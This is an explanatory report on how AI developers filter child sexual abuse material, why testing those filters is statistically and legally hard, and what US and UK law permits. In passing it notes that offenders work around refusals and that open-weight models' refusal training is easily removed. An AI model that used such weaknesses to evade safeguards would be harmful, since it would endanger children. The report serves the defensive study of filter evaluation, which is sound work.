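# Testing AI safety filters on abusive material: needs, legal limits and proposed solutions

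## How AI companies filter abuse and how abusive images are detected

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video on request, and some people use them to make content that harms or exploits others. This abusive content includes sexual images of children, intimate images of adults made without their consent, harassment, hate speech and messages that groom a child for abuse. Developers try to prevent this with safety filters, a term that covers any mechanism for blocking an abusive request or output, including the training that makes a model refuse. The obvious way to check a filter is to run abusive examples through it and count how many it stops. However, most countries make it a crime to hold or create sexual images of children.

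OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company tries to keep child sexual abuse images out of its products and why it cannot fully test its own measures. US law forbids possessing or creating these images, and OpenAI reads this as forbidding red teaming a model with them, "even simulated". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce forbidden output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. OpenAI can therefore build and release a filter against these images, but it may not create an image to test whether the filter works.

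### What the material is

These images are usually called child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds detection software, and the organisation All Tech Is Human wrote a widely used set of definitions in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). The paper defines CSAM as any image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, including lewd pictures in which no sexual act occurs. The definition excludes text, so a grooming message is abusive content but not CSAM. AI-generated CSAM ranges from pictures produced entirely by a model to existing pictures with generated elements added.

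A photograph of real abuse records a crime against the child in it. An altered image starts as an ordinary picture of a real child, which someone sexualises with software. It does not record abuse, but others can use it for bullying or blackmail. Report Remove, which lets British children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, received 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

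Even a wholly synthetic image of a child who does not exist may involve real victims, because offenders can train a generator on photographs of actual abuse, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that receives and assesses reports of such images. Synthetic images are also hard to tell from photographs. IWF analysts used to look for an overly polished finish, but they write in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that this clue stopped working in 2025. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies sort what they find into confirmed AI output, suspected AI output and unknown.

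### Where a developer can intervene

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, describes how developers train image models on huge collections of pictures, often scraped from the web with little cleaning, and how some collections behind popular models contained CSAM. OpenAI says that before training a model, it searches the data for such files, removes them and reports confirmed ones to the authorities, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for these reports. Thorn warns that even deleting every abusive file may not prevent a model from producing new ones, because a model that has learned about adult sexual content and, separately, about ordinary pictures of children may combine the two.

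The next step is to train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI does this for text, images, audio and video, but users still try to get round the refusals, so it adds further checks around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document on the risks and safeguards of its newer image generator, describes the order of these checks. A language model first reads each request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures before generation starts, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. This final check can catch forbidden pictures produced from innocuous prompts, which a filter that checks only prompts would miss.

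When a classifier flags possible abuse, trained staff at OpenAI review it. If a user uploads or requests CSAM, the company reports it to NCMEC and immediately bans the account. If abuse seems to be continuing, investigators add a supplementary report. When a user reaches the model through another firm's app, OpenAI notifies the firm and gives it a chance to remove the user. If the firm lets a pattern of abuse persist, OpenAI bans the firm.

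Checks on prompts, outputs and accounts work only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on a machine they control. Kale and colleagues consider content moderation unfeasible for these models, and note that users can easily reverse refusal training by training the model further.

### Hash matching, which finds known files

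Companies first search uploads and training data for files already identified as abusive. They do this by comparing hashes, which are short strings of digits that software computes from files. Changing one pixel changes the whole string in a cryptographic hash, so this method finds only exact copies. Offenders evaded it by resizing a picture or putting a small mark on it. In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College began developing PhotoDNA, which uses perceptual hashing to give similar pictures similar hashes.

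PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and computes a number for each small square. Those numbers form the picture's hash. A platform computes the hash of every upload and compares it with a list of hashes that NCMEC made from abuse images in earlier reports. The platform does not need the abuse images themselves, and Microsoft says nobody can rebuild an image from its hash.

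Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's exact design, but *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains a simpler function of the same kind. The software shrinks a greyscale picture and divides it into 25 squares, five by five. It gives each square a 1 if the square is brighter than the average and a 0 if it is darker. These 25 digits are the picture's hash, which for Ofcom's sample picture is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. To compare two pictures, the software measures the distance between their hashes and reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold. If the distance is the share of digits that differ, and compressing a picture changes one digit, the distance is 1/25, or 0.04, and a system with a threshold of 0.1 still reports a match. A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also matches more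 unrelated pictures. Ofcom knows of no perceptual hash that avoids both missed copies and false matches.

Hash matching finds copies and near-copies of listed images, but it does not recognise a child or an act. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two nearly identical photographs of different hamburgers may. A new photograph or newly generated image therefore matches nothing unless it is a near-copy of a listed one. Somebody has to discover a file and confirm what it is before its hash can join a list. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. NCMEC also offers a list for AI-generated CSAM, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers. That list helps detect generated images that are already circulating.

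### Classifiers, which score new files

To detect abusive files that nobody has seen before, companies use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a file is to belong to a forbidden class. Thorn's *Technical Innovation* (2025) compares it to a spam filter, which learns from old emails with known labels and then sorts new ones. Thorn trained its own CSAM classifier partly on data from the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting channel. According to Hive (2024), a company that offers Thorn's classifier to its customers, software first turns the image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Hive then deletes the original, and the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 from the embedding. The operator sets the score at which the system blocks a file or sends it to a reviewer.

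Thorn says that one classifier hit at the photo site Flickr led to 2,000 previously unknown abuse images and the rescue of a child. However, Thorn supplies the tool, and one success doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong. According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), its customers' systems matched about 1.46 million files to known hashes in 2025 and classified a further 3.8 million as suspected new CSAM. A person still has to verify the suspected files before their hashes can be added to the list of known hashes.

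Two figures determine how far a classifier can be trusted. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of abusive items that the classifier catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as abusive. To compute either, testers need files that they already know to be abusive or harmless.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) contains enough raw counts to calculate both for a lawful task. Sora was a video generator that has been unavailable since April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). One of its filters was meant to flag realistic pictures of people under 18 but allow cartoons and drawings of children.

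| Test images | Number | Flagged as a child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 |

The filter flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 images it should have flagged, a recall of 97.9%. The other three rows cover 3,385 images that it should have let pass. It flagged 366 of these, a false positive rate of 10.8%. Nearly all of the 366 were images of fictitious children. For images of realistic adults, the rate was 2.6%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which harmless images the testers included.

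Deleting every picture that a high-recall filter flags can remove a great deal of harmless material. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested ways of finding every picture of a child in training data. On one collection of captioned images, one of the best methods found 93.9% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. About two thirds of the pictures it flagged contained no child.

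False positives are a bigger problem when abusive material makes up a tiny share of the files scanned. Thorn's customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025, and its software marked about one in 78,000 as known or suspected CSAM. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless files would produce about 41 million false alarms, roughly eight times the number of files Thorn's software marked.

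### Who builds the models and who holds the files

Developers such as OpenAI and Google build generators, while hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai distribute models that other people built. Both can obtain hashes from a body like NCMEC, but with narrow exceptions neither may work with the images. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF lawfully keep the images, supply the hashes and help investigators. Police collect the files as evidence and try to find the children shown in them. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn write software and guidance for the other groups. Outside researchers, mostly at universities, study models and filters, but they generally have no more right to the material than any member of the public.

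Kale and colleagues write that police in the United States are allowed to train detectors on CSAM and assess what a generator can do, but may lack the budget or technical expertise. Developers have the expertise but are not allowed to do this work.

### Testing a detector and testing a generator

A detector test uses existing files, so it creates no new abusive images. A hotline or a police laboratory can run the detector on a set of confirmed abuse images and a set of harmless ones, count the hits and errors, and give the detector's maker the percentages without the files. Kale and colleagues confirm that hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access for building detection tools. They also point out that no public benchmark exists, so outsiders have little means of comparing detectors from different suppliers.

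Testers of an image generator need to find out which new images it can produce when someone tries hard to get them, so they have to enter prompts and look at the results. If the model fails the test, it has made a forbidden image, and testers cannot know beforehand whether it will. A hotline therefore cannot assess a generator directly, even if it has a vast archive of abuse images. Among the groups that Kale and colleagues compare, only the police are allowed to generate CSAM.

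In practice, developers need the generator to test a filter on its output, even though the filter only judges finished images. For its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gathered thousands of prompts that red teamers had designed to elicit forbidden videos. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual refusals, and passed the resulting videos through its production filters. The filters blocked 96.04% of the adult sexual videos that did not use a real person's likeness, and allowed 96.20% of the harmless material in that category. To measure the first rate, OpenAI had to produce many forbidden videos. It could do so for adult nudity, gore and extremism, but its results table has no row for child sexual abuse.

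In the card for its newer image generator, OpenAI reports that 0.52% of its test prompts for sexual content ended with an unsafe image reaching the user. The company mentions additional evaluations for higher-risk categories relating to minors but again gives no figures for them.

A hotline's archive can only partly fill this gap. High recall on old photographs or last year's generated images may not carry over to a new model's output. Generated images change so quickly that IWF analysts lost their most familiar clue within a year.

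## Why a filter cannot be built or measured without examples of abuse

A team building a classifier needs three separate sets of labelled examples: one to train the model, one to choose the score at which the system will block a file, and one to measure the result. No file should be in more than one set. A model can learn quirks of its training files, and the team picks the threshold that gives the best results on the second set, so testing on either of those sets would make the filter look better than it is.

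### Examples for training, for the threshold and for the test

Training is the task for which developers least need abusive examples. They can train one detector on lawful pictures of children and another on lawful adult pornography, then block any image that both detectors flag. They can also write out their rules and have a language model apply them, much as OpenAI's monitor does for its image generator. Kale and colleagues mention prompt classifiers that need no examples, but they doubt that such methods are enough, because written guidelines and the prompts that red teamers invent may not resemble what offenders do. They think accurate classifiers require data from offenders.

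The threshold is harder to set without examples, because a score means little until someone compares it with known answers. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying detectors of AI-generated images, a detector named LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on the "Expert" images. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random generated image above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. LASTED ranked the images fairly well, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 12% of the generated ones, because almost every image, real or generated, scored below 0.5. At the same threshold, another detector, EFFORT, flagged more than half of the real images.

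A team with generated images could check LASTED's recall at each threshold and pick a better one. A company that licenses a CSAM classifier through Hive also has to choose a threshold, but it generally has no abusive files to test thresholds on.

The files used in the final test must be new to the people who built the detector. In an annex on how it might test detection tools, Ofcom discusses ways to reduce the risk that a developer has already used the test files to build a tool. This risk is greater with abuse images because the same files turn up repeatedly, which is why hash lists work. A newly collected test set may therefore contain near-copies of the training files. Someone also has to check what each item shows, and Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to this material can cause trauma.

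### How many abusive examples a test needs

A handful of examples is not enough to measure how often a filter misses abusive images. Suppose a hotline runs a filter on 300 confirmed abusive images and the filter catches all of them. A filter that missed 1% of such images in the long run would still catch 300 in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With only 30 images and no misses, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, since 0.9^30 is about 4%.

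A filter that misses a share p of abusive items has a (1 − p)^n chance of catching all n items in a test. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one abusive image in 1,000, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 abusive images without a miss. If users upload 10,000 abusive images to a platform, a filter with a 1% miss rate lets 100 through, and one with a 10% miss rate lets 1,000 through.

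The calculation assumes that the test images are independent random draws from the material the filter will process. A hundred frames from one video therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred separate images. An overall miss rate can also hide a higher rate for one kind of image. If the 300 images divide evenly into ten kinds, the tester has only 30 of each, and even if the filter catches every image, its true miss rate on any one kind could be almost 10%.

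Small test sets produce wide margins of error in practice too. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text filter on cases of fraud, bullying and other harms. The cases written by the AI model Qwen included 28 harmful items. The filter caught 19 of them, a recall of 67.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 82.1%. The filter might therefore miss anywhere from about 18% to 51% of such items.

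### How rare abuse leads to false alarms

Even a filter with well-measured recall can be hard to use when abuse is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator produces 10 million images, 100 of them abusive, and that the filter has a recall of 95%.

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images caught | 95 | 95 |
| Abusive images missed | 5 | 5 |
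| Harmless images flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 49% |

Researchers call the last row precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who spends one minute on each flag would need about 168 hours to find 95 abusive images. At 0.001%, the reviewer would need a little over three hours. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the filter caught all 100 abusive images at the higher false positive rate, 99% of its flags would still be wrong.

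A developer can usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but the filter then misses more abuse. If the higher threshold cut recall to 70% in this example, 30 abusive images would get through instead of five. The developer can measure the drop in false positives using harmless images alone, but it needs abusive images to measure the drop in recall.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds to it. If the filter blocks a harmless picture, the user can try another prompt, but a wrongful ban or report to the authorities can do lasting damage. A developer may therefore block images at a fairly low score but require human review before it reports anyone.

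False positive rates as low as 0.001% are demanding. The text filter in *SITO* wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless English cases, which would mean 130,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless messages. In three categories, including romance scams, it flagged no harmless cases. That does not prove a rate of zero, so *SITO* uses the upper end of the confidence interval to calculate precision for those categories. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless items without one false alarm to show a rate below 0.001%, though such items are lawful to collect.

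Precision also depends on the mix of files. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, about a third of the pictures flagged by one of the best methods contained a child. The method's published error rates imply that about one in six of all the pictures in that test contained a child. If only one in 100,000 did, the same error rates would give a precision below 0.003%.

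### How filters fail on new material

All these calculations hold only if a filter's error rates stay the same after the test. The rates often change because the files a filter processes in use differ from those used to train and test it. Machine-learning researchers call this difference distribution shift.

*REALIS* suggests how large the drop in recall could be. At the default threshold, the detectors caught an average of 69.3% of the generated images in the dataset's ordinary test set, but only 44.7% in the Expert set. The false positive rate on real images averaged 16% in both, so a company that monitored only complaints about wrongly blocked images would not have noticed that recall had fallen by about a third. These detectors judge whether an image is AI-generated, not whether it is abusive. Still, a CSAM classifier trained on photographs could lose recall in the same way on synthetic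 images, and measuring the loss would require testing it on synthetic abuse images.

Text filters have similar trouble with indirect language. In *SITO*, recall was 93.6% on overt cases and 88.2% on subtle ones. Recall was 92.7% on single messages and 87.7% on conversations, and conversations produced about three times as many false alarms. Grooming usually develops over a conversation in which many messages look innocent by themselves, so a test on single messages may overstate how well a grooming detector works.

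Developers who lack real messages can have a language model write test cases, but the results may depend on which model they use. *SITO* found a recall of 93.6% on cases written by Claude, 89.5% on those by Gemini and 67.9% on those by Qwen. Although the Qwen group was small and its interval wide, that interval lies wholly below the other two. Qwen may have written harder or less clear cases. But if recall depends this much on which model wrote the test, a good result on invented messages is weak evidence of how well a filter would detect messages from real offenders.

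Offenders also use coded terms, which outsiders may not recognise. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom's revised guidance for encrypted chats lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report. Platforms thus depend partly on the police to learn what the terms mean. A classifier trained on last year's terms has no basis for flagging new ones.

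Filters themselves speed up this change. Kale and colleagues write that offenders work together to get round safeguards, so some users will replace whatever a filter reliably blocks with something else. Recall measured before launch is therefore likely to fall afterwards. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies pool the prompts people have used to try to misuse their systems, since the companies see this behaviour first. These records would give testers more realistic examples, but they come mainly from attempts that a company noticed. They are least likely to include the attempts testers need most, which are those that got past every check.

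### Why accuracy claims are hard to compare

Much of the detailed public evidence on detectors comes from lawful tasks that resemble CSAM detection in some respect. The table lists four results from such tasks.

| Detector | Who chose the test material, and what it was | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial text filter | Researchers (*SITO*): English cases of fraud, bullying and other harms | 88.6% | 1.3% |
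| Detectors of AI-generated images, on average | Researchers (*REALIS*): the Expert set | 44.7% | 16% |
| Detector of children in training data | Researchers: lawful captioned images | 93.9% | 35% |
| Sora's filter for realistic children | OpenAI: realistic and fictitious people | 97.9% | 10.8% |

None of these tests used CSAM, and nobody can rank the detectors by their scores, because each had a different task and different files.

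Figures from systems that look for CSAM tend to omit the precision and recall that a buyer would need. Thorn's classifier flagged 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025, but calculating its precision would also require the number that reviewers confirmed. Recall depends on how many abusive files the classifier missed, which no platform can know from its ordinary traffic. Outsiders cannot repeat Thorn's work either, because they cannot obtain the NCMEC files in its training data.

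In most areas of machine learning, a public benchmark solves this problem. Researchers publish a fixed set of test items with known answers, and everyone runs their systems on it, so the scores are comparable. Publishing a CSAM benchmark would spread abuse images further and invite people to break the law by downloading them, so even organisations with lawful access to CSAM have no such benchmark. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, to make public benchmarking possible. One possible arrangement is to keep the images inside a hotline and publish only the scores.

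Until something like this exists, each supplier picks its own test files, threshold and measure, so even a correct figure can mislead. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, the hypothetical filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 950 abusive images and one harmless one. Its maker could truthfully advertise a precision of 99.9%, but on the 10 million images in the earlier example, its precision would be 0.9%. Accuracy, the share of all files that a filter judges correctly, is even less informative, because a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 99.999% of those 10 million images.

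Measures that combine both kinds of error can also hide one of them. Researchers often use the F1 score, which combines recall and precision into a single number. By this measure, EFFORT came second among the detectors in *REALIS* on the Expert images, although it wrongly flagged 59% of the real ones. To compare two suppliers, a buyer needs the recall and false positive rate of each at a stated threshold, and a description of the abusive and harmless files used to measure them. The comparison will still be rough unless both filters were tested on the same files.

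### Ofcom's rules on previously unseen images

British regulation is about to increase demand for classifiers that recognise new images. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom finalised a set of measures under the Online Safety Act 2023, which obliges platforms to limit illegal content. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) explains that Ofcom wants certain services to detect previously unidentified CSAM images. The measure is in a new code of practice for user-to-user services, where people can see what other users share.

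The rules are not yet in force. The government laid them before Parliament on the day Ofcom published them, which began a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. Martin thinks this will probably be in February 2027.

According to Martin, the duty to look for unseen images applies to large platforms and covers only content that users share publicly, not private messages. Ofcom says it has no power to make companies scan people's own devices. Ofcom also dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images. It intends to consult in spring 2027 on extending automatic detection to other harms.

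News reports are roughly right to call the measures requirements, but the steps in a code are not mandatory in themselves, according to a UK government memorandum on Ofcom's crisis-response measures. The law treats a platform that follows all the relevant steps as having met its duty, but a platform may use a different method if it can show that the method works equally well. A platform that chooses its own method must therefore produce evidence that the method works, and for a CSAM classifier that evidence ultimately depends on abusive test images.

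The same package makes false positives more harmful. Platforms that host user-shared content will have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want. A platform that acted on classifier flags without careful review could permanently ban innocent users. When Ofcom first proposed its measures on automatic detection, the Society for Computers and Law article *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* objected that they described a process for assessing technology without setting concrete parameters, and questioned whether users could predict how such a rule would work in practice.

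Britain has official accuracy standards, but they apply to a different power, Ofcom's technology notices, which can order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written for the regulator by the consultancy PUBLIC, compared accrediting a tool through an audit alone with an audit plus independent testing on illegal and harmless files. PUBLIC estimated that a scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up, about five times as much as one with audits alone. Much of the difficulty lay in the illegal files, which few organisations may handle and which must be stored and used in a secure place. PUBLIC also questioned whether accreditation should last for the proposed four years, since a tool's performance could decline in that time.

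In May 2026 Ofcom backed audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to the regulatory news service MLex in *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The UK government published the final standards in September, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse). When Ofcom finalised its new codes in November, it had not announced any accredited tools.

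## What the law forbids and whom it exempts

When a developer tests an image generator for abusive output, its staff create, view and store images, and may send them to colleagues to label or later train a classifier on them. Under US federal law each of these acts can be a separate crime, and the main statutes contain no defence for research or safety testing. The few exceptions mostly help people who report or destroy what they find.

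### Which images US law covers

Federal statutes still use the term child pornography. Section 2256 of the U.S. Code applies it to a picture of sexually explicit conduct that meets any of three conditions: its production involved a real minor, it is a computer image "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, or someone altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. A photorealistic AI image of a child who does not exist can meet the second condition.

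Section 2252A of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to distribute, receive or possess such pictures. Defendants can defeat most of these charges by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the picture. They cannot use this defence for an altered picture of an identifiable child. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that most of the federal AI cases its author had seen involved altered pictures of real children. A developer might struggle to prove the defence for its own model's output, because the training data may include photographs of real children and section 2252A has no rule on whether training on a photograph counts as using the child in it.

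A second statute, Section 1466A of the U.S. Code (*Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*), covers much of the material this defence would protect. It applies to obscene pictures of minors in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Another branch of Section 1466A covers graphic pictures that appear to show a minor in intercourse or certain other acts. For these, prosecutors need only show that the picture lacks serious value.

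A tester's good motives may count for little under the *Miller* test, which concerns the value of the work as a whole. The tester could still argue that a picture made to check a filter has scientific value, but would be doing so as a defendant in a criminal trial.

### Creating, possessing and viewing

Section 1466A makes it a crime to knowingly produce an obscene picture of a minor, whether or not the producer shares it. The sentence is five to twenty years for a first offence. Federal law applies if the producer used equipment that has crossed a state or national border, which is true of almost any computer. The statute also punishes attempts, so a tester who deliberately asks for a forbidden picture could face a charge even if the model refuses. The "knowingly" requirement gives some protection to a tester whose innocuous prompt yields an abusive picture, but the tester then possesses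 it.

Possession carries up to ten years under section 2252A, or up to twenty if the child is prepubescent or under 12. The statute offers a narrow defence to possession charges if the defendant had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported it to a law enforcement agency and gave the agency access. The defendant must not have let anyone else see the images in the meantime. Section 1466A contains the same defence, and section 2252 of the U.S. Code (2020), which covers pictures made with real minors, has a nearly identical one.

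This defence suits someone who comes across a file by accident, but it is little use to a tester, who may need hundreds of images. It also applies only to possession, so a person who deliberately generated a single image and deleted it a minute later could still be charged with producing it.

Viewing an image without saving it can also be a crime. Section 2252A covers anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" child pornography, which would include opening a file on someone else's server. Section 1466A does not make viewing a separate offence, but it does cover receiving.

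In findings that accompany the statutes in the U.S. Code (2022), Congress justified the law by describing each viewing of an image as a renewed violation of the victim's privacy and a repetition of the abuse. It also concluded that defendants and their lawyers should not receive copies of the evidence if the government lets them inspect it. Since Congress would deny copies even to defence lawyers, researchers who want to build a test set are unlikely to persuade it easily. But this reasoning is about victims, so it applies less clearly to a picture of a child who never existed.

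### Retaining, sharing and training

Companies that run online services must sometimes keep abusive files. Under section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider with actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible. Providers do not have to monitor users or scan for files, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

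The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, requires providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. Providers may keep the contents longer to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. They must store the files in line with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. The Act also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

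The part of the Act most relevant to testing lets a provider keep files longer, but only files it has already reported. A company could argue that this covers testing, because improving a detector helps prevent exploitation. However, the Act does not mention training or testing, and it does not permit a provider to collect more files or create new ones.

A developer that sent its test results to an outside laboratory for labelling could be distributing CSAM, an offence with a minimum sentence of five years under section 2252A of the U.S. Code. Companies can send images to NCMEC through the official channels but cannot receive images from it. Section 2258C allows NCMEC to give providers hashes but not the images themselves, and providers may use the hashes only to stop online child exploitation. Police may not return reported images to a provider either.

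The REPORT Act created one protected group outside government, the vendors that NCMEC hires to support its work on reports. They are immune from most lawsuits and criminal charges unless they act negligently, recklessly or for an unrelated purpose. A vendor must encrypt the files, let as few employees as possible access them and undergo an independent security audit every year. Congress has therefore let private companies handle these files under strict conditions, but only to help NCMEC.

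None of these statutes names training as a separate crime, but a developer normally has to possess the images to train on them. Kale and colleagues describe a possible way round this, in which a provider extracts embeddings from CSAM it has found on its own platform and trains a detector on those. This may be lawful in certain cases. However, section 1466A counts stored data as a visual depiction if someone can convert it into an image, so the legality of keeping embeddings may depend on whether anyone can reconstruct the pictures from them.

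### What the courts have decided about synthetic images

American courts have treated images of real and imaginary children differently for more than 20 years. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an opinion published by Law.co, sets out the four Supreme Court decisions behind this distinction.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it at home. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban sexual images of real children, whether or not the images are obscene. The Court reasoned that the images record a child's abuse, that circulating them adds to the harm and that selling them gives people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban possession of these images even at home, because Ohio was trying to protect the children in them rather than control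 what the owner thought.

*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned images made without children. An adult-entertainment trade association challenged a 1996 law that banned any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged paedophiles, that banning them would help shrink the market for real ones, and that prosecutors could no longer prove which pictures were real.

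The Court rejected all four arguments. It held that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it, and that the link between the images and later abuse was too remote. It reasoned that if virtual images were a perfect substitute for real ones, few producers would risk prosecution by abusing children. It also held that the government cannot suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech that resembles it. The decision did not protect obscene images, and the Court did not consider altered pictures of real children.

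Congress responded in 2003 with a law that included section 1466A, which covers only pictures that are obscene or lack serious value. In its findings, Congress relied on experts who expected realistic computer-generated images to remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, but image generators have since made them cheap.

Anderegg's case tested the new statute against the old decisions. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop to make hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring obscene material to a minor. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld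 that dismissal.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's equipment had crossed state lines, but the appeals court replied that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. The judges also refused to limit *Stanley* to pictures of adults, because that ruling rested on the privacy of the home. They then considered whether obscene virtual images were more like ordinary obscenity or like pictures of real children. The government conceded that no real child appeared in the images, and its reasons for treating them like real CSAM were the ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for stronger evidence of a link to child abuse, but the judges found that the government had only repeated its old claims.

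The judges had misgivings about the result, and two of the three wrote separately to invite further guidance from the Supreme Court. They raised the possibility, which the government had not argued, that synthetic images could increase demand for real abuse images if developers or offenders train generators on them. This would weaken the 2002 decision's assumption that virtual images can exist without harming any child.

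### Why the ruling does little for companies

Anderegg still faced the charge of producing the images, and testing a generator also involves producing images. The ruling protects a person who possesses obscene material at home, but a company's office or data centre is not a home, and its employees would normally need to share the results with one another. The concession that no real child was involved was also important, and a developer cannot be sure that none of its model's outputs will resemble an identifiable child.

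The ruling is also limited to the facts of one prosecution in one federal circuit. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (Counsel Stack), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction under section 1466A for receiving obscene anime images, holding that the Constitution does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. *Seaton* does not directly conflict with the other ruling, because it concerned receipt rather than possession at home. But it shows how little protection remains once an image comes from outside the home. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

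OpenAI's position that US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, "even simulated", is therefore nearly right for the test developers most want to run. A company that deliberately asks an image generator for realistic sexual pictures of children risks prosecution for production, even if every child is imaginary. *Free Speech Coalition* still protects wholly virtual pictures that are not obscene, but a tester cannot know before generating a picture whether a jury would find it obscene.

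However, the claim is too broad if it is applied to all testing. The federal statutes discussed here cover visual depictions, so a developer can run written requests through a prompt filter with no image generator connected. It can also test detectors on lawful pictures, or have a hotline test them on real abusive material. Kale and colleagues write that developers either test lawful stand-ins for the forbidden images or avoid such tests. The law explains why developers do not test for the images directly, but not why a company would run no tests at all.

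### Who may do what

Kale and colleagues compare whether four groups may access CSAM, access hashes of it, train on it or generate it. Members of the public may do none of these. AI developers and providers may access hashes but generally may not access CSAM or train on it, and they may never generate it. Reporting hotlines may do everything except generate CSAM. Police may do all four.

The entries for developers come with a qualification. Developers can sometimes use embeddings from their own platforms, and they can get limited access to existing files through a hotline or the police. The comparison covers only images and takes a mainly American and Western view. It appeared a month before the *Anderegg* appeal ruling, which qualifies the entry on public access as it applies to private possession at home but leaves the ban on generation in place.

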